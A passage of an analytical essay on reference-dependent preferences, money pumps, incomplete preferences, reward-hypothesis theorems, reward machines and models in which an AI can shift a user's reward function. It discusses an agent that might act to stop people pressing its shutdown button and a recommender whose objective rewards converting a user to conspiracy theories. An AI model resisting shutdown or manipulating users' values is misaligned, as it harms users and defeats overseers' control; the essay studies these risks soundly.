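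In the running example, this theorem gives a rule for the agent that owns nothing, which the incomplete-preference specification lacked. Multiplying the valuation that ranks the mug higher ($10 against $6) by 6/11 and the one that ranks the pen higher ($12 against $5) by 5/11 doesn't change which swaps pass both tests. The sum of the rescaled valuations is then higher for the pen by (−4 × 6 + 7 × 5)/11 = $1. An agent with these two rescaled valuations refuses both swaps, asks the same prices as before, and takes the pen when it owns neither item.

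The choice between the two axioms also determines whether status quo bias brings an endowment effect. To remove the effect of being richer, Masatlioglu and Ok compare the mug with its fair price, the sum $p that an agent without an endowment would consider equally good. WTA equals WTP if and only if $p is appealing from the mug and the mug is appealing from $p. The weak axiom permits this, so an agent could buy or sell the mug at $5 and the pen at $6 and still refuse to exchange one for the other.

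Such an agent demands an extra $4 to exchange the mug for the pen, yet it would sell the mug for $5 and then buy the pen for $6, in effect paying $1 for the same exchange. Under the stronger axiom, everything in Q(x) other than x must have strictly higher utility than x. This rules out such an agent, because the mug and its fair price cannot each be strictly better than the other. So Masatlioglu and Ok are right that status quo bias does not imply an endowment effect, but an agent that moves only to what is better on every criterion will show both.

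### Loss aversion and choice cycles

Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 model starts from losses instead of from the status quo. In its simplest form, an agent endowed with the bundle x values the bundle y at

Uₓ(y) = Σ uᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ),

where yᵢ − xᵢ is the change in the amount of good i. Loss aversion here means that uᵢ(t) < −uᵢ(−t) for positive t. Additional gains and additional losses also matter less and less, which is called diminishing sensitivity.

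This model always produces an endowment effect. Let v be the function for mugs and m the function for money. The selling price, WTA, satisfies m(WTA) = −v(−1), and the buying price, WTP, satisfies −m(−WTP) = v(1). Loss aversion makes −v(−1) larger than v(1), so WTA exceeds WTP. In the running example, −v(−1) is 10 and v(1) is 5, so the agent sells at $10 and buys at $5. If it also counted money losses double, its WTP would fall to $2.50.

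The model does not guarantee status quo bias. Masatlioglu and Ok take an agent for whom gaining a mug is worth 1, gaining a sum of money t is worth t^0.8, and losses count double. Starting from nothing, the agent prefers a mug and $100 to $103 alone, by 40.81 to 40.76. Once it owns the mug and the $100, it will give up the mug for another $3, because it loses 2 and gains 3^0.8, or about 2.41. The extra $3 is worth much more when the agent counts from $100 than when it counts from zero, so the agent is less inclined to choose the mug and $100 when it already owns them. Only the version without diminishing sensitivity, which the running example uses, always avoids this result.

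Diminishing sensitivity can also make an agent trade in a cycle. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) gives an example with three bundles of two goods, x = (1, 3), y = (2, 2) and z = (3, 1). Gaining one unit of good 1 raises value by 12 and losing one unit of good 2 lowers it by 10, so the agent moves from x to y and then from y to z, with a net gain of 2 each time. Returning from z to x means losing two units of good 1, which lowers value by 14, and gaining two units of good 2, which raises it by 17, so the agent makes this move too, with a net gain of 3. Losing just one unit of good 1 would lower value by 13, so losing the second lowers it by only 1 more.

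An agent like this is open to a money pump, a series of trades that it willingly accepts and that leaves it with what it had at the start, minus a small fee for each trade. Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent can escape the standard version by looking ahead, but that other versions work even against agents with foresight.

Munro and Sugden exclude cycles directly. They keep the usual assumptions of consumer theory for each endowment and add that if a chain of willing exchanges leads from x to y, then the agent must not strictly prefer x to y when it holds y. They assume that agents trade without considering how a trade will alter their later preferences, so the condition protects even agents with no foresight. They defend the condition by arguing that people who trade in markets might learn not to have preferences that others can exploit, and that reluctance to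 leave the status quo discourages every step of a cycle.

They also give a formula that meets the condition. With r as the endowment, A(r) a positive scaling factor, and 1 > ρ ≥ β, let

u(x, r) = A(r) [Σ γᵢ rᵢ^(ρ−β) xᵢ^β]^(1/β).

If ρ is greater than β, holding more of a good raises its weight. Take ρ = ½, β = −½, equal weights γᵢ and A(r) = 1. An owner of four coffees and one tea scores that bundle at 0.44 and the reverse bundle at 0.20, while an owner of the reverse bundle scores them the other way round, so neither will swap. Yet every exchange the agent does accept raises ν(x) = [Σ γᵢ xᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ), which doesn't depend on the endowment, so no series of accepted trades can return the agent to a bundle it has given up. If the agent can also trade tiny amounts at fixed prices, and holds some of every good, it will stop only where ν is as high as its budget allows, and its reluctance to trade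 won't affect what it ends up with. This last result doesn't apply to the mug owner, because mugs can't be traded in tiny amounts.

The mug-and-pen agent is safe from exploitation for the same reason. It accepts a swap of objects only if the new object's plain value is more than twice the old one's, so after n swaps the plain value of what it holds has grown by a factor of more than 2ⁿ, and it can never return to where it started. It is also safe when trades include cash, because the total plain value of its objects and money never falls in a trade it accepts. An agent with λ below 1 overvalues what it lacks and can easily be exploited. If λ were ½, the agent would pay up to $3.50 on top of the mug to get the pen, then up to $2 on top of the pen to get the mug back, so a trader could repeat the two swaps and take money from it each time.

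### When the reference is an option on the menu

All these models require someone to observe the endowment. *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2019) assumes that the reference point is one of the options on the menu and infers which one from the agent's choices, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin derive it from the agent's expectations. In Lim's model, the agent has a fixed ranking of options by how strongly they attract its attention. The highest-ranked option on the menu becomes the reference point, and the agent maximises the utility function associated with it. Lim proves that choices from a finite set of options fit this model if and only if every menu contains some option such that WARP holds across all subsets of that menu that contain the option.

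The condition can fail. Suppose someone takes the pen from a menu of mug, pen and voucher, but takes the mug when offered only the mug and pen, and the voucher when offered only the pen and voucher. Removing the voucher changed the choice, so the voucher must have been the reference in the full menu. Removing the mug also changed the choice, so the mug must have been the reference too, but a menu can have only one. Lim's model rules out this pattern, so it is testable. It also needs fairly few utility functions, at most ten for an agent with ten options, although those options form 1,013 menus of two or more.

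The mug-and-pen agent as described does not fit this model, because it makes different choices from the same menu. It fits if "keep the mug" and "acquire the mug" count as different options, but that is the enlarged-outcome specification again, so Broome's worry about splitting outcomes applies.

Lim's condition also does not prevent money pumps. Offered a mug, a pen and a voucher, an agent may choose the mug, but when offered two at a time, choose the mug over the pen, the pen over the voucher, and the voucher over the mug. If the pen is the reference whenever it is available, the first three choices come from one utility function and the last comes from another. A trader could then lead the agent from mug to voucher to pen and back to mug, collecting a fee at each step. A designer who learns such a model from data would have to check for cycles separately.

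### What an unexploitable agent still gives up

Immunity to money pumps is a weak guarantee, since an agent that never trades has it too. Suppose the mug owner can swap the mug for the pen today, and tomorrow anyone holding the pen can exchange it for the mug and $8. The agent would accept tomorrow's exchange, which scores 5 + 8 − 12 = 1, but it refuses today's swap and so never receives that offer. It ends up with only the mug, which is worse under both of its valuations than the mug and $8 it could have had.

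The order of offers also matters. If an agent that owns a $5 mug is offered a bag worth $11 and then a coat worth $20, it takes the bag and refuses the coat, because $20 is less than twice $11. If the coat is offered first, the agent takes it and keeps it.

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, two speakers, J and N, disagree about how much such losses matter. J argues that competition gives systems controlling valuable resources an obvious reason to avoid being money-pumped, but no similarly compelling reason to avoid path-dependent preferences. N replies that avoiding path dependence keeps a system from passing up gains, and expects sufficiently capable AI systems not to pass them up. N is right about the mug owner's $8, but it is less clear whether the remedy is to give the agent a complete ranking.

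### A committee with vetoes

J's position comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. In an essay he later partly retracted, Wentworth imagined an agent that keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom and keeps a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, yet nobody can exploit it. He argued that we can treat any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximisers that trades only when no member objects. Financial markets were his main example, because each trader can refuse a deal.

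Wentworth's committee is close to Masatlioglu and Ok's theorem about criteria, with each criterion as a member that holds a veto. In the theorem, the agent maximises the sum of the criteria when it holds nothing or when several options pass every veto. Wentworth's committee has no rule for these cases.

The retraction came in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), where the committee consists of the two authors choosing a pizza together.

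| Utility to | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

John and David receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and either of them can veto an offer. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

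Before the offers begin, they can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over the first move with some probability and David gives up his over the second with another. They choose the probabilities so that the chance of ending with anchovy stays the same. If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, John should give up his veto for certain and David should give up his with probability 7/9. The chance of ending with anchovy remains 16.8%, while the chance of mushroom falls from 10.4% to 5.6% and the chance of pepperoni rises from 23.2% to 28%, so both expect to be better off.

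Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any system that prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. They argue that such a system can gain by filling in its missing preferences, possibly at random, and that a system with no such triple already maximises a utility function. The mug owner has such a triple, where A is the mug, B is the mug plus $1, and C is the pen. By their argument, the owner would do better to commit beforehand to some swaps it would otherwise refuse.

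Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument depends on uneven foresight. John and David judge each offer without considering later ones, but when they sign the contract they know and agree on how likely each offer is. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences were set in advance by a designer, evolution or a training process. If John and David looked ahead while trading, the value of a topping would depend on how many offers remained and what they had learned, and the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

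### Planning ahead with gaps in the ranking

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, has proposed building AI agents with gaps in their preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. The proposal could fail if agents tended to fill in those gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) denies that any theorem shows that agents that don't maximise expected utility will follow strategies worse than others available to them.

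Against the contract, Thornley argues that John and David lose out only because they are short-sighted. An agent that can plan should reject any sequence of trades if another sequence does at least as well on all its utility functions and better on one, and it may choose freely among the rest. A mug owner following this rule would foresee the $8 and accept the pen today. It gains nothing from a contract and still has no preference between the mug and the pen. A short-sighted agent does lose the $8, but it doesn't know this, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. This is a good reply if the agent is supposed to change itself, but a weaker one if, as Wentworth and Lorell suppose, a far-sighted designer must build a short-sighted agent. Even then, the designer may have reasons to want gaps in the agent's preferences.

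Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves theorems about planning. The only condition on the agent's preferences is Suzumura consistency, which means that they contain no cycle with a strict preference. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that this is all rationality requires and proposes a rule for choosing with such preferences. Petersen adds memory to Bradley's rule by requiring the agent to avoid any currently acceptable plan that was strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another currently acceptable plan.

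Memory matters because an agent that chooses freely between unranked options can lose money through a series of trades. It might exchange the mug and $1 for the pen, and later the pen for the mug alone, without acting against a preference. Petersen's results depend on how the agent plans and on the decision tree it faces, which is a branching diagram of choices and chance events.

| How the agent plans | Decision tree | Result |
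|---|---|---|
| Considers only the current choice, using Bradley's rule without memory | No chance events | Nobody can force it into a sure loss, though it may still drift into one |
| Chooses the best plan afresh at each step | No chance events, or chances that don't depend on what it plans to do afterwards | It never follows a plan strictly worse than another available plan |
| Reasons backwards from the end of the tree | Chance events of any kind | As above |
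| Chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it | Chance events of any kind | As above, because it never reconsiders |

The last approach is the easiest to prove safe, but it may require the agent to act against its own preferences at a later step. Gustafsson argues that detailed versions of it have serious problems.

Theorists also disagree about which plans count as worse when outcomes depend on chance. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* compares two principles that conflict in the running example. Suppose one gamble gives the agent the mug on heads and the pen on tails, and another gives the pen and $1 on heads and the mug and $1 on tails. Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the second gamble, because it offers the same chances of the mug and the pen, each with an extra $1. But the agent has no preference between the mug and the pen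 plus $1, or between the pen and the mug plus $1, so however the coin lands, it doesn't prefer what the second gamble gives. Statewise maximality therefore allows it not to prefer the second gamble. A designer has to choose between these principles before claiming that an agent never passes up a gain.

The remaining dispute is over whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule keeps its gaps in any useful sense. Once it has picked a plan that ends with the pen, it behaves just like an agent that prefers the pen. Petersen replies that what matters is which plans were acceptable at the start, and compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. We can predict where the mule will end up once it starts walking, but it still picked its direction arbitrarily. In a comment on the article, Wentworth objects that shutdown depends on the agent's actual behaviour. An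 agent that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might act to prevent anyone from pressing it. I think this objection succeeds against the mule comparison, since the arbitrariness of the initial choice doesn't help someone who later tries to press the button. The objection doesn't affect the theorems about exploitation.

Petersen also considers agents that don't foresee every later choice. If no new outcomes appear as the tree grows, the agent's choices among the outcomes acceptable at the start remain arbitrary. If new outcomes do appear, the agent may have to treat some gaps as preferences, but only up to a limit. The proof of that limit assumes that the tree contains no chance events and that outcomes fall into separate classes, where the agent ranks every pair within a class and no pair across classes. The mug and the pen alone satisfy the second assumption,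 since each forms its own class, but adding cash violates it. The agent can then rank the pen plus $4 against both the mug and the pen alone, but it still can't rank the mug against the pen. The limit is therefore unproven for an agent that trades with money.

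## Theorems on reward functions: when value depends on history

After deciding what the mug owner wants, a designer must express it in a form a learning program can use, which in reinforcement learning is usually a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identified five conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true. The mug-and-pen agent's preferences break the fifth whenever its observations don't show what it is holding.

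### Preferences over histories

In this setting, a transition t is one observation and the action that follows it. A goal is a ranking of finite histories, and of gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only determines which histories can happen.

The first four conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify expected utility. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A if a coin toss might replace either one with the same third gamble C. Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A ranking meets all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns a number to each history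 such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average u.

A reward follows immediately. If h·t is the history h with the transition t added at the end, let

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, up to a constant. If the reward is plain value added, an agent that started with the mug and swaps it for the pen goes from 5 to 1, so the swap has a reward of −4. An agent that started with nothing goes from 0 to 6 when it takes the pen, so taking the pen has a reward of 6. However, r(t; h) can depend on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

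### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward needs one more condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two gambles A and B, and put the same transition t before each of them. There must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the agent prefers t·A to t·B by γ(t) times as much as it prefers A to B. A ranking contains no direct measure of "how much", but choices between mixtures can supply one:

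[1/(1+γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A,

where ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. If γ(t) = 1, each side is a fair coin toss between A and B. On the left t comes before A, on the right it comes before B, and the agent must not mind which of the two it delays.

A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

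with the empty history worth 0. To see where this comes from, replace A with h and B with the empty history in the axiom, take utilities, and multiply through by 1 + γ(t). The reward r(t) now depends on the transition alone. Because γ can differ between transitions, the formula covers plain sums, discounted sums and tasks that end and start again.

### A morning gift that reverses the afternoon's ranking

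Suppose an assistant gives the agent the mug in the morning (transition t_M) or the pen (t_P). In the afternoon the agent sees a sign reading "mug or pen?" and goes home with one of them. The sign is the same on both kinds of day, and nothing else the agent observes shows what it is holding. Let h_M be an afternoon in which it takes the mug and h_P one in which it takes the pen. For any morning transition t, the theorem implies that

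u(t·h_M) − u(t·h_P) = γ(t)[u(h_M) − u(h_P)].

With plain value added, the left side is 5 − 1 = 4 after the mug and −1 − 6 = −7 after the pen. Since γ(t) is never negative, the bracket would have to be positive after the mug and negative after the pen. The bracket is the same in both cases, so no Markov reward fits. Setting γ(t) to 0 doesn't help, because that makes the agent indifferent between the two afternoons instead of reversing its preference. The "changes only" function has the same gaps, so it fails in the same way.

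The agent that receives nothing in the morning prefers the pen by 1, so the bracket equals −1. The formula would then require γ(t_P) = 7 and γ(t_M) = −4. A multiplier of 7 is odd but coherent, since it means that the gift of a pen makes everything afterwards matter seven times as much, but a multiplier of −4 would turn every later benefit into a harm.

The repair is to show the agent's current holding on the sign. Afternoons after the mug then begin with "holding the mug" and afternoons after the pen with "holding the pen", so the theorem no longer treats them as the same continuations. With γ = 1 throughout, these rewards work:

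- receiving the mug, 5; receiving the pen, 6
- keeping either object, 0
- swapping the mug for the pen, −4; swapping the pen for the mug, −7

The totals are 5 and 1 on mug days and −1 and 6 on pen days, matching the table in the first section. Changing the first two rewards to 0 gives the "changes only" function.

### Weaker and stronger conditions

Bowling and colleagues built on a series of such conditions from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). In that paper, an agent moves between states and ranks only trajectories in which each step begins where the last one ended. Memorylessness requires that the path to a state not affect how the agent ranks gambles that start there. Additivity is stronger, and implies that an agent can optimise each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. Path-obliviousness, the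 strongest, makes any two trajectories with the same start and end equally good.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility | Mug-and-pen agent, holding hidden | Mug-and-pen agent, holding recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any u over trajectories | Fits | Fits |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 | Does not fit | Fits |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Does not fit | Fits |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | Does not fit | Does not fit |

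This framework would allow the pen's 7, because the multiplier m(t) can exceed 1, but not the mug's −4. Except when γ(t) = 0, memorylessness is equivalent to the fifth axiom without its upper limit on γ.

The last row shows the difference between loss aversion and plain value. An agent that swaps the mug for the pen and then swaps back loses 4 + 7 = 11, although it ends up where it started. Under the bias specification, the agent loses no utility on the same round trip, because its real utility is just φ(mug) = 5 and φ(pen) = 6.

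Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour instead. A designer names a set of acceptable policies, and they asked whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Suppose the agent's actions don't affect how often it visits each state. The two acceptable policies together collect each of the four possible rewards once, and so do the two unacceptable policies, so the two pairs have the same total value. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

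The mug-and-pen agent has the same structure. Without memory and with γ = 1, the two days on which it keeps its gift would need to have the same total value as the two days on which it swaps, but the actual totals are 11 and 0. Abel and colleagues also give the example of the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. But even when a reward can express a task in each of two environments, there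 may be no single reward that works in both, so a designer needs to know where the agent will operate.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that counterexamples like these don't settle which tasks are expressible, whereas some later papers give necessary and sufficient conditions. The papers disagree about what it means to express a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that a reward can always produce one desired policy, by giving 1 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for any other. Abel and colleagues give a case in which even one policy is inexpressible, because a second policy differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues answer that the two policies lead to identical histories, so a goal about outcomes can't distinguish them. That seems right, but rewarding a single policy still conveys very little. In the example, a reward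 of 1 for keeping and −1 for swapping makes the agent refuse both swaps, but the agent would also refuse the pen plus $100.

### Expressing a goal and choosing one

A reward function with enough memory can express any ranking of histories that meets the first four axioms, so expressibility is a weak test of a specification. Adding the current holding to the state is the enlarged-outcome specification in different notation, and it again raises Broome's question of whether prior ownership is a difference worth recording. The plain values satisfy all five axioms without memory. Incomplete preferences fail the first axiom, so extra memory doesn't make them expressible. If the agent's preferences change, the state can record which ones it had and when, but this doesn't settle whose valuation should count.

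Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people's behaviour departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as Kahneman and Tversky's experiments showed. They reply that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. That is true, but applying this reply to the mug owner means treating the refusals as poor pursuit of a goal that satisfies the axioms. This is the bias specification, and the theorem does not justify it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* puts the burden on the designer. Writing a Markov reward for a goal imposes all five axioms on it, so the designer should ask whether they are appropriate.

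Deriving a ranking of policies from a ranking of histories also involves a choice. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho call this one natural view among several. This definition ignores any temporary preference, however long it lasts.

### How much of the past to record

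State augmentation can be practical or infeasible, depending on the reference point. If the reference point is the current holding, the state only needs to record whether the agent has a mug, a pen or nothing. If it is what the agent held seven days ago, the state must include its holding on each of the last seven days, because each will become the reference point in turn. Even if the agent always holds one of the two objects, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible records, and with ten objects there are ten million.

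A valuation that depends on history often requires only a summary of that history. For example, a gambler who counts gains and losses from the start of the evening needs only the net total so far. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses such a summary to match an expert's whole distribution of total rewards. Its policies depend on the current state, the time step and the reward accumulated so far, because searching through all history-dependent policies is intractable.

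Habits can also be summarized by one number. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives the example of a habit stock z, which becomes αz + (1 − α)c after consumption c. The person's utility depends on c − z. If α is 0.9, someone used to two cups of coffee a day who drinks four will have a habit stock of 2.2 the next day.

Haskell's main result identifies the smallest memory that a given set of history-dependent preferences requires. Two histories can share a memory state if they meet three conditions:

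- They end in the same physical state.
- The agent values every future plan equally after either one.
- Both conditions still hold after any identical next step.

Every adequate memory must contain at least as much information as the state formed by merging all such histories. For a mug-and-pen agent that values only what is still to come, all histories that leave it holding the mug would merge into one state.

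The result assumes that the agent has a complete ranking and is dynamically consistent, meaning that it agrees in advance with the choices its later self will make. The result therefore does not cover the agent, described in the section on philosophical arguments, that pays on Monday to force Wednesday's swap. Haskell also leaves forward-looking targets to future work. Reference points based on expectations are hard to store because an agent's expectations depend partly on its plans. A designer can record an old forecast as a number, but changing the agent's policy would change the forecast.

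Once the reference point is part of the state, an agent that plans ahead can also choose actions for their effect on it. Suppose α is 0.5, utility is c − z, and the agent has four cups of coffee to drink over two days. Each cup on the first day adds 1 to that day's utility but raises the second day's reference point by 0.5. A cup on the second day adds 1 with no later reduction, so the agent saves all four for then. The reward may describe a person's habit correctly even if that person would not want an assistant to plan this way.

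### Reward machines

A reward machine stores the memory in a small automaton beside the environment, with a finite set of machine states and a starting state. Each transition in the environment can move the automaton to another machine state, and this move determines the reward. The machine for the running example has three states, "nothing", "mug" and "pen". Receiving the mug moves it from "nothing" to "mug" with a reward of 5, and swapping the mug for the pen moves it from "mug" to "pen" with a reward of −4. Finitely many states can't represent a continuously varying habit stock exactly, so a designer would have to round it.

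The agent must also be able to see the machine's state. Suppose the machine tracks the holding, but the agent sees only the question "mug or pen?" and is equally likely to have been given either. Always taking the mug earns an average of (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and always taking the pen earns (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5. The agent will therefore learn to take the pen every time, even when it was given the mug, although the reward correctly penalises giving up the mug. If it can see the machine's state, it will keep whatever it was given and earn an average of (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5.

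Combining the environment's state with the record of history also multiplies the number of states. An environment with 1,000 states and a seven-day record of which of two objects, a pen or a mug, the agent held each day has 128,000 combinations. A learner that treats each combination separately needs data on all of them, and nothing it learns while holding the pen carries over to days when it holds the mug. Sharing what it learns across combinations reduces the data it needs, but the learner may then wrongly carry over values that should differ.

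Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying goals by the orderings of policies they can express. Reward machines can express some tasks that several other formalisms cannot, including formulas about what must "always" or "eventually" happen, but those formalisms can also express some tasks that reward machines cannot. They argue that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They also warn that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward, because their reward models take a single transition and return a number.

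### Learning the memory as well as the reward

Early work on reward machines, by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues, assumed that someone supplies the machine, while later methods learn it from experience. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), these later methods are fragile when rewards are noisy. If the same swap earns −4 one day and −4.2 the next, a learner that tries to reproduce every reward exactly has to attribute the change to a difference in history, and may add machine states for reference points that don't exist.

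*RLAF* (2025) replaces numerical rewards with comparisons. An automaton scores stretches of behaviour, for example by the number of subtasks completed and the distance to the next one, and the agent learns a reward from the resulting preferences. The paper proves that the learned policy is close to optimal for the true history-dependent goal, assuming consistent preferences, enough exploration and a reward model that can express the goal. The method is most useful to a designer who already knows what the agent should remember, because the automaton generates the preferences. It does not infer a person's reference point from their choices.

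Even a designer who knows which facts matter may be unable to observe them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that assigns probabilities to hidden states and averages the states' features, weighted by those probabilities. If its model of the environment is wrong, the resulting errors in the probabilities carry through the averaged features into the learned reward.

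In the running example, the effect on behaviour can be large even when the rewards are right. Suppose the agent holds the mug, but its tracker assigns a probability of only 0.6 to the mug and 0.4 to the pen. The expected reward is 0.4 × (−7) = −2.8 for taking the mug and 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4 for taking the pen, so the agent gives up the mug. It will keep the mug only if the tracker's probability for the mug is above 7/11, or about 64%.

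## Formal models in which the reward function itself changes

An agent's reward can be computed from what it holds only if its reward function stays the same. The preference-change specification has several reward functions, and an AI system may be able to influence which one its user has. Becker's and Bradley's accounts explain why a person's valuation might change, but not what someone else who can change it should aim for. Micah Carroll and colleagues model this case as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

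### One process with several valuations

A DR-MDP has five parts:

- a set of states s, which describe the world outside the person
- a set of evaluative states θ, which cover anything in the person that affects how they judge events
- a set of actions a for the AI system
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probabilities of the next state and the next evaluative state together
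- a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each θ

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, which no action can alter. Here the system's actions can change θ, the person's evaluative state. Any R_θ can also score steps taken while the person was in a different state, so a mug owner's valuation can be applied to the days before she owned the mug.

Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly. A person's reward function in a given θ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would return if run on that person at that moment. The result would include moods, beliefs and mistakes as well as tastes. For the mug owner in the running example, the method would return $10 whether ownership had changed her tastes, taught her something about the mug or biased her judgement. A DR-MDP can therefore describe all three cases, and a designer can use one without assuming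 that the owner's tastes changed.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. The model is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. In the paper's main example, which is normatively ambiguous, an AI system recommends content to Bob. At each step it can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in an influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

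| Bob's valuation | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, the natural valuation gives 30 to a system that always does nothing and −300 to one that always shows the theories. The influenced valuation gives them −300 and 300 respectively, and the best policies under the two valuations are opposites.

Suppose the designer scores each step by the valuation Bob has at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob is still in his natural state, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, the conspiracy theories total −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing totals 10H. The system therefore leaves Bob alone when there are two steps, where the totals are 0 and 20, but turns him into a conspiracy theorist when there are three, where they are 100 and 30.

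### Putting the valuation into the state

In state augmentation, the designer adds θ to the state and writes one reward function that depends on both θ and the original state. The augmented state contains all the relevant facts, but it doesn't determine the reward for a step that changes θ. At least two valuations apply to such a step, the one before the change and the one after, and the designer has to choose which to use to score it. The usual convention is to use the valuation at the time of the action, which is the calculation that converted Bob.

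Let U be any rule that assigns a number to each whole history of states, evaluative states and actions. Carroll and colleagues prove that for every such U there is an ordinary Markov decision process with exactly the same optimal policies. To build it, they put the entire history into the state, set the reward to 0 at every step but the last, and make U the reward at the last step. Some rules need less memory. Scoring each step by the current valuation, for example, requires only the current θ. Standard methods apply once the designer has chosen U, so the remaining problem is how to choose it.

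The answer can't come from the structure of the problem either. In a companion example, Diana is tired, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Her payoffs are the same as Bob's. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least consider nudging Diana, yet a rule based only on the payoffs must treat them alike. A designer could add facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether the system deceives anyone. This is manageable for one example but much harder for an assistant that affects someone's hobbies, politics and health at once.

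### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives a designer could choose. It defines a system as influencing a person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences the person. Side effects count, even if the system gains nothing from them.

| Objective | Valuation that scores each step | How it can fail |
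|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person has at that step | Favours moving the person to valuations that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The one the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection, so it gives the freest hand to influence |
| Initial reward | The one the person starts with | Locks in early preferences, and can make the person miserable by their later ones |
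| Natural shifts reward | The ones the person would have had if the system had done nothing | Gives up on improving the person's valuation beyond its natural course, and still permits some harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would be under inaction | Often leaves nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current one, counting only the immediate step | Still favours influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
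| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks as correct | The designer must justify the pick, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All reachable ones: the policy must do at least as well as inaction under each, and no other such policy may improve on it | Often leaves nothing but inaction |

The failure of initial reward is the least obvious, because a system that ignores later preferences would seem to have no reason to change them. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial valuation gets him to write. He then finds that he hates the life and scores it at −10 a step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses the valuation based on his original ambition. Natural shifts reward fails in the same case, as does privileged reward if the designer privileges the ambition.

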